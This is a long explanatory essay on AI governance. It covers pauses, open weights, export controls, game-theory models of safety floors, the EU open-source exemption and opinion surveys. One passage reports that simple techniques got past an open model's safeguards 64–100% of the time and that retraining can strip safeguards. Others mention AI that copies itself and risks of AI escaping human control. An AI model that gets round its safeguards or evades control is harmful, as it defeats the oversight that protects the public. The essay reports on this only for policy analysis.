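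Anthropic had released Fable 5 widely that same week. If it had also published the weights, the order could have shut down Anthropic's own service but not the copies on other people's computers. A regulator who can withdraw a model can approve it on weaker evidence, because a mistake is reversible, but has to get the decision right before release if the weights will be open.

The order also shows why some people want models that governments can't recall. Officials apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor, that other public models could do the same thing, and that applying this standard would stop nearly all new releases. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company also said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set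 out in law. A foreign business that had built a product on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model overnight, without a full explanation. If the weights had been open, the business could have kept using it. Whether that is a benefit or a danger depends on how much one trusts the officials.

Regulators can't rely on an open model's safeguards either. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Even much better safeguards would give limited protection in an open model, because users can retrain it to remove them. Users can't as easily restore knowledge the model never learned, so developers have started to leave some knowledge out of training.

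### What Moonshot left out

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the text Kimi K3.1 Pro learned from and from the practice tasks used in its later training, but kept general programming. The model scored 81.0% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these precautions.

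The precautions therefore lowered the score by only about a tenth, and the model still outperformed its predecessor. This suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes from general programming skill, which customers want. Filtering might work better for subjects that have less in common with everyday tasks, such as biological weapons, but we can't infer that from the Kimi test.

Moonshot also stated a modest goal, which was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." An open model can meet that standard and still be very dangerous, as long as a closed model is more dangerous. The standard also loosens every time a closed developer makes progress. If closed developers paused, it would stop loosening, which would indirectly restrain Moonshot's open releases too.

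### China's draft export controls

China has proposed controls that would apply before a model is released. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, companies could not export some of these at all, including AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code or at copying itself, and would need a license to export others, including the weights of frontier models. The possible criteria for a frontier model include at least two trillion parameters (roughly, weights), at least 10^26 operations in training, and a top-ten ranking on a leaderboard. Kimi K3.1 Pro, in the three-trillion class, meets the first criterion. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule, which would cover models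 of that size only if their developers also used "important data," meaning data whose leak might endanger national security or the economy.

China's proposed AI export controls are looser for open source. They exempt anything already public, even technologies that companies otherwise could not export. For new open-source work, Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson as promising "automatic licensing," which lets a company export the work once it has registered the export.

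Public technology is exempt because nobody can take back published weights, but the exemption also gives companies a reason to publish before the final list takes effect. ChinaTalk reports that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, which no earlier draft had required. This partly closes the gap, though it is less clear when publishing a model on the internet counts as exporting it.

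Colville regards the automatic license as the main uncertainty. If registration is a formality, the draft changes little for open models below the level of an outright ban. If officials use it to delay Chinese companies' releases or ask for changes, China will have a check before publication, the only stage where one can work.

Exempting open models from development rules, as the EU's AI Act does in part, keeps them available but gives up some of the rules' protection. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can deal with catastrophic risks while letting anyone publish any model under any circumstances. This seems right for a model that could cause a catastrophe after one download. The argument doesn't apply to most rules about how models are used. A bank that discriminates in its lending breaks the law whether its model is open or closed, and an inspector may find it easier to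 examine a model whose weights are public.

### The three pairs compared

Regulation can change how open weights and a pause interact. If regulators test open models before release and block the most dangerous ones, outsiders will have weaker models to build on during a pause. Open weights and a pause would then conflict less, but only if the rule also covered the foreign companies that publish most of the best open models.

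| Measures | Interaction | Main reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and open weights | Mostly conflicting | People outside the pause can continue from a recent model | A longer lag, less access to chips, or limits on the most dangerous releases |
| Pause and regulation | Mostly reinforcing | Tests can start a conditional pause, evaluators can verify it, and laws can bind rivals | Inconclusive tests, poor access for evaluators, or a total ban that leaves no new models to test |
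| Open weights and regulation | Dependent on conditions | Regulators can't recall published weights, but they can still punish harmful use | Whether the rule covers development or use, and whether it applies before release |

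## What do game-theory models show about combining rules?

In a game-theory model, researchers can impose one rule on a group of companies, see how the companies respond, then replace it with another rule while keeping everything else the same. They can calculate V(S), the outcome under a set of measures S, even for sets that no government has adopted. But the companies are invented, and the researchers choose their costs and aims.

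To build a model, researchers specify the players, the order in which they move and what each one gains. They then work backward, finding the last player's best move in every situation and then the best move for the player before, who can foresee that reply. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) recommends this approach for studying regulators and AI companies, and calls the first player's strategy "the best response to the best response." More recent models take the rules as given and study how two companies respond to them and to each other.

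### Two companies and a safety floor

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a game between two companies. One develops a general-purpose AI model, and the other, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as summarizing doctors' notes. A regulator announces a safety floor, or minimum level of safety, for one or both of them. The developer then raises the AI model's safety from zero to some level, and the specialist can raise it further but can't lower it. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue. If either company pulls out, both get nothing.

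The simplest version leaves out everything except safety, which here means an amount of investment in arbitrary units. Let s₀ be the level the developer reaches, s₁ the final level, and d the developer's share of the revenue. With the numbers in Laufer and colleagues' example, the payoffs are

Developer: d × s₁ − s₀²

Specialist: (1 − d) × s₁ − (s₁ − s₀)²

Revenue equals the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so each further step costs more than the last.

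Suppose the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation. The specialist adds 0.25 of safety whatever the developer has done, because adding more would cost it more than the extra revenue it would receive. The developer stops at 0.25 for the same reason. Final safety is 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.50 the companies already reach. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist must do all the work. That costs the specialist 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so selling the product is still just worthwhile. The developer also receives 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before the rule. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the final level falls to 0.49.

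Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring, meaning that a safety rule leaves the product less safe than it would be with no rule. The developer can profit this way only because the floor guarantees that the specialist will invest in its place. Without the floor, if the developer invested nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the developer would earn 0.125.

A fall of 0.01 is trivial, but a lower floor can reduce safety by more. The developer earns half the value of the floor if it invests nothing, and this becomes its best choice once the floor passes 0.375. A floor of 0.37 therefore has no effect, but a floor of 0.38 cuts final safety to 0.38, about a quarter below the level with no law.

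In their proof for the 0.49 floor, Laufer and colleagues also let the companies bargain over the revenue split once they know the rule. The developer gets almost 88% of the revenue and invests 0.245, the specialist breaks even, and final safety is again 0.49.

### Higher floors and floors for both companies

The next table also assumes the equal split. The rows for no floors and for floors on both companies come from Laufer and colleagues, and the other rows follow from their formulas.

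| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor above 0.50 can't backfire as long as the companies stay in the market, because they have to meet it. A floor of 1 doubles safety even if it applies only to the specialist. The developer then invests just enough to keep the specialist in the market, and takes all the profit.

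With floors of 0.50 and 1, final safety is the same as without regulation, but both companies earn more. They couldn't have achieved this by agreement. If the developer invested 0.50, relying on the specialist's promise, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25, and the developer would earn just 0.125. The developer can foresee this, so it doesn't invest that much. The law makes the specialist's promise credible, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

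Even in a model this simple, whether rules for developers and rules for specialists reinforce each other depends on how strict they are. Here V is final safety, so a positive interaction means that the two floors reinforce each other. With a floor of 0.50 on the developer and 0.38 on the specialist, final safety is 0.75, the same as with the developer's floor alone. The interaction is 0.75 − 0.75 − 0.38 + 0.50 = +0.12. It is positive because the specialist's floor alone lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.38, but does no harm once the developer has a floor too. If the specialist's floor is 1 instead, the interaction is 1 − 0.75 − 1 + 0.50 = −0.25, because the developer's floor then adds nothing to safety, although it still changes who pays.

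Covering both companies isn't enough either. Floors of 0.10 and 0.45 would leave final safety at 0.45, because the developer could still cut its investment from 0.25 to 0.10.

### Would real rules backfire?

In the journal version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (2026), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari also let the companies invest in performance. They proved that at least one weak floor backfires whenever costs rise with the square of investment and the companies would have invested in both safety and performance without a law. They also solved 49,686 versions of the game under three bargaining rules and found backfiring under all three, but only in a narrow range of floors and with modest effects. A wider range of floors left both companies better off.

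Laufer and colleagues call a rule weak if it requires no more than companies would do anyway, so even a modest law can be strong if companies would otherwise do very little. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (MichaelDickens, 2026) instead uses "weak" for light-touch laws that would be easier to pass than a ban on superintelligence.

That matters for catastrophic risks. Backfiring requires some safety to lose, and in the model companies invest voluntarily only because customers pay for it. Customers will pay for a medical assistant that makes fewer mistakes. They have much less reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons, which mostly protect other people. If companies would invest nothing in such safeguards without a law, no floor can backfire. (Real companies may invest for other reasons, such as their reputation or their employees' wishes.)

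The result also depends on the specialist being able to replace any work the developer leaves out. Laufer doubts this in a Fast Company Middle East essay, *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, because a medical software company can't easily find weaknesses it inherited from the underlying model. If the specialist can't replace some of the developer's work, a product could meet its floor on paper but be less safe than it appears. On the other hand, a specialist that can choose among several developers may avoid the careless ones. Laufer and colleagues think such competition could plausibly reduce backfiring, but their model has only one developer.

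The wording of the rule matters too. The floor applies to the finished product, so the specialist must supply any safety the developer leaves out. If the law instead required the specialist to add a fixed amount of safety to whatever it received, the developer would gain nothing by cutting back, and in the equal-split example it would still invest 0.25. Requiring certain tests on a medical product is closer to this second kind of rule than requiring a certain accuracy rate.

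There is little evidence that any of this has happened. Laufer and colleagues used no data, and describe their claims as "model-based existence results, rather than direct policy prescriptions." They offer comparisons from other industries. In the 1990s, American courts held the online service Prodigy liable for users' posts because it moderated them, while its rival CompuServe escaped liability because it didn't. Congress responded with Section 230, which protects such services from liability. The Prodigy case shows that a badly designed rule can discourage effort, but it differs from the model because Prodigy was penalized for its own work, while the developer in the model relies on somebody else's.

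Amazon's use of delivery contractors is a closer match. Journalists documented both fatal crashes involving these contractors and strict Amazon policies that put pressure on them, while Amazon argued that the contractors were responsible. But this counts as backfiring only if Amazon would have done more for safety if the contractors had had fewer duties, and the investigations don't establish that.

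The model is still a useful warning to anyone who wants to regulate AI products and leave developers alone. It shows that a regulator who sets a minimum standard for products should ask what developers already do, and whether they would keep doing it. It doesn't show that every rule for specialists is bad. It also isn't an argument against the accelerationists' whole package, since Ramaswamy and Perault mainly want to punish harmful use rather than set a minimum standard.

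### When a law rewards openness

A law can also change how open a model is. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a game in which a developer already has a model and chooses its openness, w, from nearly 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open). The law sets an openness threshold, and a developer whose model falls below it pays a penalty, which represents the cost of legal duties that don't apply to open models. The specialist then improves the model.

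Let a₀ be the model's performance before the specialist's work and a₁ its performance afterward. The developer's payoff is

[e × w + d × (1 − w)] × a₁ − a₀ × w − c × a₁ × (1 − w) − penalty, if w is below the threshold

Here e is the value of a good reputation for openness, d is the developer's share of revenue from the closed part, and c is the cost of running the model. A developer that opens its model gives away some revenue and pays to document and release the model, but it gains reputation and passes running costs to the specialist. The specialist can improve an open model more cheaply and can hardly improve a closed one at all.

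Qiu and colleagues give an example with a weak model, where a₀ is 0.1, c is 0.05 and e is 0.1.

| | No regulation | Threshold of 0.6, penalty of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Almost 0 | 0.6 |
| Developer's share, d | 53% | 97% |
| Final performance | 0.102 | 0.275 |
| Developer's payoff | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| Specialist's payoff | 0.048 | 0.109 |

Both companies gain because the specialist can now make a much better product, but they need the penalty to reach this outcome. At a 97% share, the developer would earn about 0.092 by staying closed and 0.058 by opening the model up to the threshold, so without a penalty it would stay closed. The penalty cuts the closed payoff to 0.042, so the specialist can agree to the 97% share knowing that the developer will open the model.

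Qiu and colleagues also give a general formula for the penalty at which a developer switches. It assumes final performance is the same whether or not the model is open, which isn't true in their game. In their own example, the formula would wrongly predict that the developer stays closed. Comparing the payoffs directly avoids this error.

With a stronger model, the developer has more revenue to lose. A penalty may still lead it to open up, but the specialist then gains at the developer's expense. If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the developer pays it and stays closed. If the penalty and threshold are both very high, the developer may withdraw the model.

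These results depend heavily on assuming only one specialist. Qiu and colleagues describe an earlier game-theory model with several specialists, where partial openness leads the early ones to hold back improvements so that they can compete with later arrivals. Everyone, including consumers, can end up worse off than if the AI model were closed.

As evidence, Qiu and colleagues compare models released up to 2024 and find that the more capable ones tend to have more closed components. Their data contain some errors, such as listing Gemma 2 and two Qwen models as closed although anyone could download the weights. The pattern fits the prediction that developers of strong models prefer to keep them closed, but it doesn't test how developers respond to a legal threshold. Since then, one company has still chosen to release the weights of a model close to the frontier, Kimi K3.

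### The EU's open-source exemption

The European Union's AI Act has an exemption for open models. Open Future's *European Commission clarifies conditions for benefiting from exceptions* locates it in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). Developers of qualifying general-purpose models don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or companies that build on the model. If they are based outside the EU, they don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

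The European Commission explained the conditions in July 2025. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the model must have a free and open-source license, its developer must not make money from it, and its weights, architecture and instructions for use must be public. The most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, don't qualify however open they are. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the EU's AI Office bases its enforcement on them. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) says the main obligations for general-purpose models are generally unchanged.

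The exemption is worth only as much to developers as the duties it removes, so its effect depends on the Act's other rules. Few developers would publish their weights to avoid documentation that took little work, but heavier duties would give them more reason to publish. A government that tightened its rules for closed models could therefore end up with more open ones. This shouldn't happen with the most capable models in the EU, since their developers keep the duties whether or not they publish the weights.

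Limiting the exemption to weaker models also fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that both companies can gain only when the model is weaker. But the ban on making money fits their example badly. The developer in that example opens only part of its model and gets nearly nine-tenths of its income from the closed part. If it had to open the whole model and rely on its reputation for income, it would earn 0.058 and spend 0.1, so it would not choose to open. The EU's exemption may appeal mainly to developers who never expected to charge for the model, such as universities, or to companies that profit from something else.

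The EU also can't use this model to decide where the exemption should end, because the payoffs don't include the harm someone might do with the weights. Qiu and colleagues assume that more openness and better performance are generally good, but acknowledge that a regulator must also consider safety.

### Combinations that nobody has modeled

The obvious next step is to model safety floors and open weights in the same game. An earlier version of the backfiring paper calls this a ripe area for analysis because, as Laufer and colleagues note, adapting a model can weaken its safeguards, especially when its weights are open. In their game the specialist can never reduce safety, so a floor of 0.50 on the developer reliably produces a product with a safety level of 0.75. If users could remove the developer's safeguards, the same floor would guarantee much less, and a floor on the finished product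 might be more useful. Whether to regulate developers or specialists could therefore depend on whether the weights are open.

*Policy mix framework for AI regulation* (2025) applies game theory to direct regulation and technical standards, but no published model appears to combine a pause with rules on open weights or with safety duties.

Laufer and colleagues' game comes closest to modelling a pause when a safety floor is so high that the developer decides not to build. In the equal-split example, a floor of 0.70 on the developer alone makes it pull out, because it would earn 0.475 and spend 0.49. If the specialist also has a floor of 1, the developer's revenue rises to 0.50, so it goes ahead. Adding a second rule can therefore restart development that the first had stopped, because it makes the final product safer and more valuable.

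This resembles a conditional pause, but the game has only one round. A real pause gives researchers time to make safety cheaper, and gives rivals and users of open weights time to catch up. A game that captured these effects would need at least two developers, several rounds, and an estimate of how fast outsiders can improve a published AI model. It would also need to count harm to people who never buy the product, since the payoffs in both games include only the companies' profits.

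## What do surveys find when they vary one feature at a time?

Unlike game-theory models, which use invented companies, surveys can show how real people respond to hypothetical rules. The answers can help a government guess which packages voters would accept, though they don't show whether a measure would work.

Pollsters usually ask about one idea at a time, and most ideas sound good that way. *AI Governance*, by the nonprofit Fathom, points out that nearly everyone says yes when asked whether children's safety matters, which does little to help anyone write a policy. In spring 2026, Fathom asked people to rate twenty principles for a good future with AI. It then added trade-offs to the principles, such as verification "even if it slows innovation," and finally made people choose between them. A conjoint experiment forces such choices more systematically.

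### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg ran one on AI regulation for *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asking people which of two proposals they preferred.

| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
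| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

The next pair might be a government plan for innovation and a company plan for safety. Three features with two options each make eight possible proposals.

Real proposals rarely offer such variety. Lundgren and Tallberg regard the EU's AI Act as close to a combination of safety, government and international rules, and the current American approach as close to innovation, firms and national rules. If a pollster asked people to choose between those two and most picked the European one, we couldn't tell whether they wanted safety, distrusted companies or liked international cooperation. In the experiment, governments develop the rules in half of the safety proposals and half of the innovation proposals. If people prefer governments, that raises support for both groups equally, so it can't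 explain a difference between them.

Researchers summarize the choices with two statistics. The marginal mean of an option is the share of proposals with that option that people chose:

MM(safety) = safety proposals chosen / safety proposals shown

If nobody cared about a proposal's purpose, this would be 50%. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the change in a proposal's chance of winning when one feature changes and the others stay the same, averaged over every version of the others. The other two features have four combinations here, so

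AMCE(safety) = ¼ Σ [P(safety, c) − P(innovation, c)],

where c is one of the four combinations and P is the probability that somebody picks the proposal over a random rival. Because each feature has two equally common options, the AMCE for safety is also the marginal mean of safety minus the marginal mean of innovation.

An average like this can hide an interaction. Suppose safety made a proposal 20 points more popular if a government developed the rules, but only 5 points more popular if companies did. With an even mix of the two, the AMCE would be 12.5 points, the same as if safety added 12.5 points in both cases. But if governments developed the rules in nine-tenths of real proposals, safety would add 18.5 points on average.

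In a conjoint experiment published in 2022, Soenke Ehret asked people in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China when they would restrict or prohibit an AI system. Unlike Lundgren and Tallberg, who varied the rules, Ehret varied features of the system itself, including its economic effects and its respect for norms such as privacy. Both kinds of feature strongly affected people's answers, and countries differed considerably in how much the norms mattered for prohibition.

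### What people in seven countries preferred

The company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults for Lundgren and Tallberg in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each country. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. They also rated every proposal from 1 to 7.

People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of just over 12 points. The gaps between government and firms, and between international and national rules, were each about 3 points. Whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation therefore mattered about four times as much as either of the other features.

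The 56% understates how often people chose safety over innovation. The survey software never paired two identical proposals, so both proposals had the same purpose in three-sevenths of the pairs. Those pairs pull the average toward 50% because they didn't pit safety against innovation. In the other four-sevenths, people must have chosen safety about 61% of the time, since 3/7 × 50% + 4/7 × 61% is about 56%.

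The preference is clear, but it may not be intense. Making a proposal about safety raised its average rating by only 0.22 points, and even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the scale. People chose the first proposal they saw 56% of the time, so coming first helped a proposal about as much as being about safety did. This doesn't bias the comparison, because each option came first equally often. About two-fifths of respondents failed a demanding attention check, but the results were slightly stronger among those who passed.

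The results differ greatly between countries, which the averages don't show. The table gives AMCEs in percentage points, and a minus sign means people preferred the opposite. An asterisk marks a gap that could easily be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
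| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

In China and India, the preference for safety fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant when Lundgren and Tallberg left out the survey weights. The overall figure of 12.5 points counts each country about equally. Weighting by population would make it much lower, because China and India have most of the surveyed countries' combined population.

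Preferences also depended on how AI was used. People strongly preferred safety in all three uses: the workplace, policing and warfare. They favored government rules over company rules by 4.6 points in policing, but had no clear preference between the two in the workplace. Their preference for international rules was strongest in warfare. A poll about "AI regulation" in general would miss these differences.

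Lundgren and Tallberg predicted that people on the left would favor government rules more than people on the right. They measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the state's duty to provide for people, and found only modest differences. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable cared more about safety.

Social position made a larger difference than ideology. Among people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs, the safety effect was 8.5 points smaller than among people with none of these, and the preference for government was 8.6 points larger. If legislators and their advisers resemble the first group, they may underestimate how much other voters care about safety.

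### Do people judge the features separately?

The interaction formula works for popularity as well as harm if V is the percentage of the time that people choose a proposal. A positive interaction then means that two features reinforce each other.

In the supplement to *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the estimated interaction is +1.3 points between safety and government, +0.7 between government and international rules, and −0.4 between safety and international rules. None is statistically significant. The standard errors are about 0.8 points, so an average interaction of much more than 3 points is unlikely for any pair.

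Lundgren and Tallberg found one weak exception. When they also allowed for an interaction among all three features, safety and government reinforced each other by 2.3 points in national proposals (p = 0.027) but by only about 0.4 in international ones. The difference between those figures could easily be due to chance, and testing several interactions makes it more likely that one will look significant by luck.

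For these features, adding up the effects of a package's parts predicts its popularity quite well. People would choose the most popular combination (safety, government and international rules) about 59% of the time, and the least popular (innovation, firms and national rules) about 41% of the time.

This is good evidence that people can judge features of AI regulation separately, but it has two limits. First, the published tests combine all seven countries, so opposite interactions in different countries could cancel out, as could opposite reactions within a country. Second, none of the three features is a measure that a government could adopt. A plan to strengthen safety might require testing, require licenses or impose a pause, and people who support the goal may disagree about all of these.

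### The same ban with different alternatives

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers measures much closer to those campaigners argue about. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, and had them choose between pairs of policies.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory standards, or a ban | 66% to 21% |
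| A ban, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| No new local data centers, or data centers without AI rules | 57% to 21% |
| Data centers with AI safeguards, or no new local data centers | 47% to 38% |
| Data centers with AI safeguards, or data centers without AI rules | 73% to 6% |

The AI Policy Institute campaigns for AI safety rules, so its interpretations need some care. An earlier release, *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, described the institute's mission as showing how Americans feel about AI and getting lawmakers to act. The institute now calls itself an independent research organization, but its founder, Daniel Colson, also runs a separate lobbying group. The institute recruited voters from opt-in online panels and reports a margin of error of 4.2 points.

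AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) publishes every question, which makes the results much more useful. The ban would be an immediate pause, making it illegal "for the time being" to build AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved that they would be safe. The standards would require companies to guard their most advanced models against extreme risks, such as helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control.

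Support for this pause was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was mandatory standards. A supporter of a pause could quote the first figure and an opponent the second, and both would be reporting the same poll accurately. The two results are consistent, because a voter who ranks standards first, a pause second and no regulation last would choose the pause over no regulation and standards over the pause. Democrats, Republicans and independents all produced that ranking overall.

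Support for the ban on local data centers also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative included safeguards, although the wording of the ban was the same both times. This shows the problem with asking about a measure alone. People still have to compare it with something, and if the pollster doesn't say what, they have to guess. Those who imagine a choice between a ban and no rules may answer very differently from those who assume that Congress would otherwise pass a testing law.

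The data center ban kept two-thirds of its support when the alternative improved, while the ban on more powerful AI kept one-third. One likely reason is that people also object to data centers over noise, electricity prices or land use, which rules for AI models wouldn't fix.

The institute overstates this result in places. AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports "majority support" for a data center with safeguards, but only 47% chose it over a ban. It also reports that majorities of both parties would accept one. Those majorities come from a question whose only alternative was a data center without AI rules, so voters who wanted neither could not say so. When a ban was an option, Democrats split evenly, with 44% on each side.

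The safeguards were also a package, which could include safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks, and help for workers, such as retraining. Any of these might have won people's support. Researchers could vary them separately in a conjoint experiment to find out which ones mattered.

Questions that offer no alternative can produce much larger majorities. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Although this resembles a pause, only 21% preferred a pause to mandatory standards. The pause question concerned AI more powerful than today's, which need not be smarter than humans. But some of those who agreed with the first statement may also have thought mandatory standards would satisfy it.

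A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, found a similar pattern. Nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. So more than a third must have supported both. They may have wanted both policies together, or preferred either one to the status quo.

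The AI Policy Institute's questions can't distinguish these possibilities because respondents couldn't choose both a ban and standards. The Future of Life Institute wants something close to that combination. Without knowing how popular the combination is, nobody can calculate how the two policies interact in public opinion.

Comparing the two surveys also shows how other features affect an answer. In the conjoint experiment, Americans chose safety over innovation about 65% of the time when the proposals had different purposes. The institute's poll found a broadly similar preference, with 69% favoring more safety review and 19% a focus on opportunity. But when the conjoint proposals differed in who developed the rules, people chose government over companies only about 52% of the time, while the institute found 62% for government-led standards and 24% for company-led ones. The wording probably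 explains part of this difference, since the institute specified that companies would judge their own compliance. People in the conjoint also had a proposal's purpose and level to consider, and who developed the rules seems to have mattered less to them.

Americans' views on international rules also vary with the question. In the conjoint, they had no clear preference for such rules. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most common answer, but among people who chose an institution, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. People may well trust a partnership because its members can check one another, and care much less whether it is international.

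### Adding pauses and open weights

No published conjoint experiment appears to have varied a pause or the release of model weights. The closest large one, in Gallego, Kuo and Raviv's *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, concerns international agreements. It surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China between June and August 2024, and varied how many countries would take part, who would write the proposal, how strong enforcement would be, and which problem the proposal would address. Respondents strongly preferred broad participation, favored a leading role for the United Nations and supported some forms of enforcement.

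When Gallego and colleagues asked people directly which risks worried them, autonomous weapons and job losses came up most. In the conjoint experiment, however, agreements that protected personal data did best. The researchers suggest that people may expect international rules to work better for privacy than for weapons or jobs. If so, ranking policies by how much people worry about each problem would put them in the wrong order.

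A conjoint survey that varied pausing, open weights and regulation would cover all eight packages, including those with no obvious advocate. About 2,000 people judging nine pairs each would probably be enough to detect interactions of 3 or 4 points, based on the precision of the American results in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

The hardest part would be making every package believable, especially one that combines a government-enforced pause with light regulation. Researchers could drop that combination, but they would then have less evidence for separating the effect of a pause from that of strict rules. They could instead describe the pause in that package as voluntary, but "pause" would then mean different things in different packages.

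They would also have to leave out most of the detail. Lundgren and Tallberg used only three features to keep the comparison manageable. Splitting openness into its eight components would require people to compare two columns of eight entries every time, and a detailed pause would add several more rows. Researchers could run several smaller experiments instead, but they would miss interactions between features that never appeared in the same experiment.

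Even a perfect survey would measure approval, which can differ sharply from effectiveness. Voters might like a package that combines a pause with open weights without realizing that outsiders could use the weights to catch up. They might also approve of a weak safety floor that, as in the game between a developer and a specialist, leads the developer to do less. A survey could find no interaction between two measures in approval, even if one seriously undermines the other in practice.

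Taking part in a conjoint experiment might also change what people think. An and Zhu (2026) have registered an experiment to test this, with a planned sample of 2,000, in *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*. Participants will rate how important efficiency, safety and privacy are in AI systems that manage traffic. Most will then choose between systems that trade these goals against one another, while a control group reads a neutral description. Everyone will then rate the goals again. If the choices change people's priorities, conjoint experiments may predict voters' responses after a long public debate better than their responses today.

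## Can experts or scoring schemes rate measures one by one?

Voters can say which AI measures they would accept, but experts are better placed to judge which would work, so researchers have asked experts to rate long lists of measures. Others have scored the wording of laws and policies, which at least records what governments have adopted or proposed. Both methods usually score each item separately, so they tend to miss interactions between items.

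### A survey about 27 measures

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that developers of the largest models could take. The experts worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Three of the six researchers who ran the survey were at the pro-pause Future of Life Institute. People from industry were the least likely to reply, making up 17% of the 303 people invited but only 8% of those who answered.

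For each measure, the experts said how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction and other serious threats to public health, and harmful discrimination. Uuk and colleagues told them to assume that the law required the measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. They recommended eight measures.

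| Measure | Experts who agreed, from lowest to highest across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Outside checks on how companies test their models | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audits | 59–79% |
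| Risk thresholds that halt development or release | 51–78% |
| Filters on what goes into and comes out of a model | 51–84% |

The risk thresholds are a form of conditional pause, so most of these experts thought such a pause would help with all four risks. Several doubted that companies would stop when their competitors didn't, even though they were told to assume a legal duty and a competent regulator.

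Experts disagreed more about some other measures, including better information security and a ban on high-stakes uses. They also tended to think measures would work better against concrete dangers than diffuse ones. For example, a filter can screen for the genetic sequence of a virus, but it is much harder to define an output that damages democracy.

These percentages show how many experts agree that a measure is effective, not how large its effect would be. An expert who thinks audits would cut a risk by a tenth and one who thinks they would halve it might both "strongly agree" that audits are effective. A measure with 87% agreement could therefore achieve less than one with 75%.

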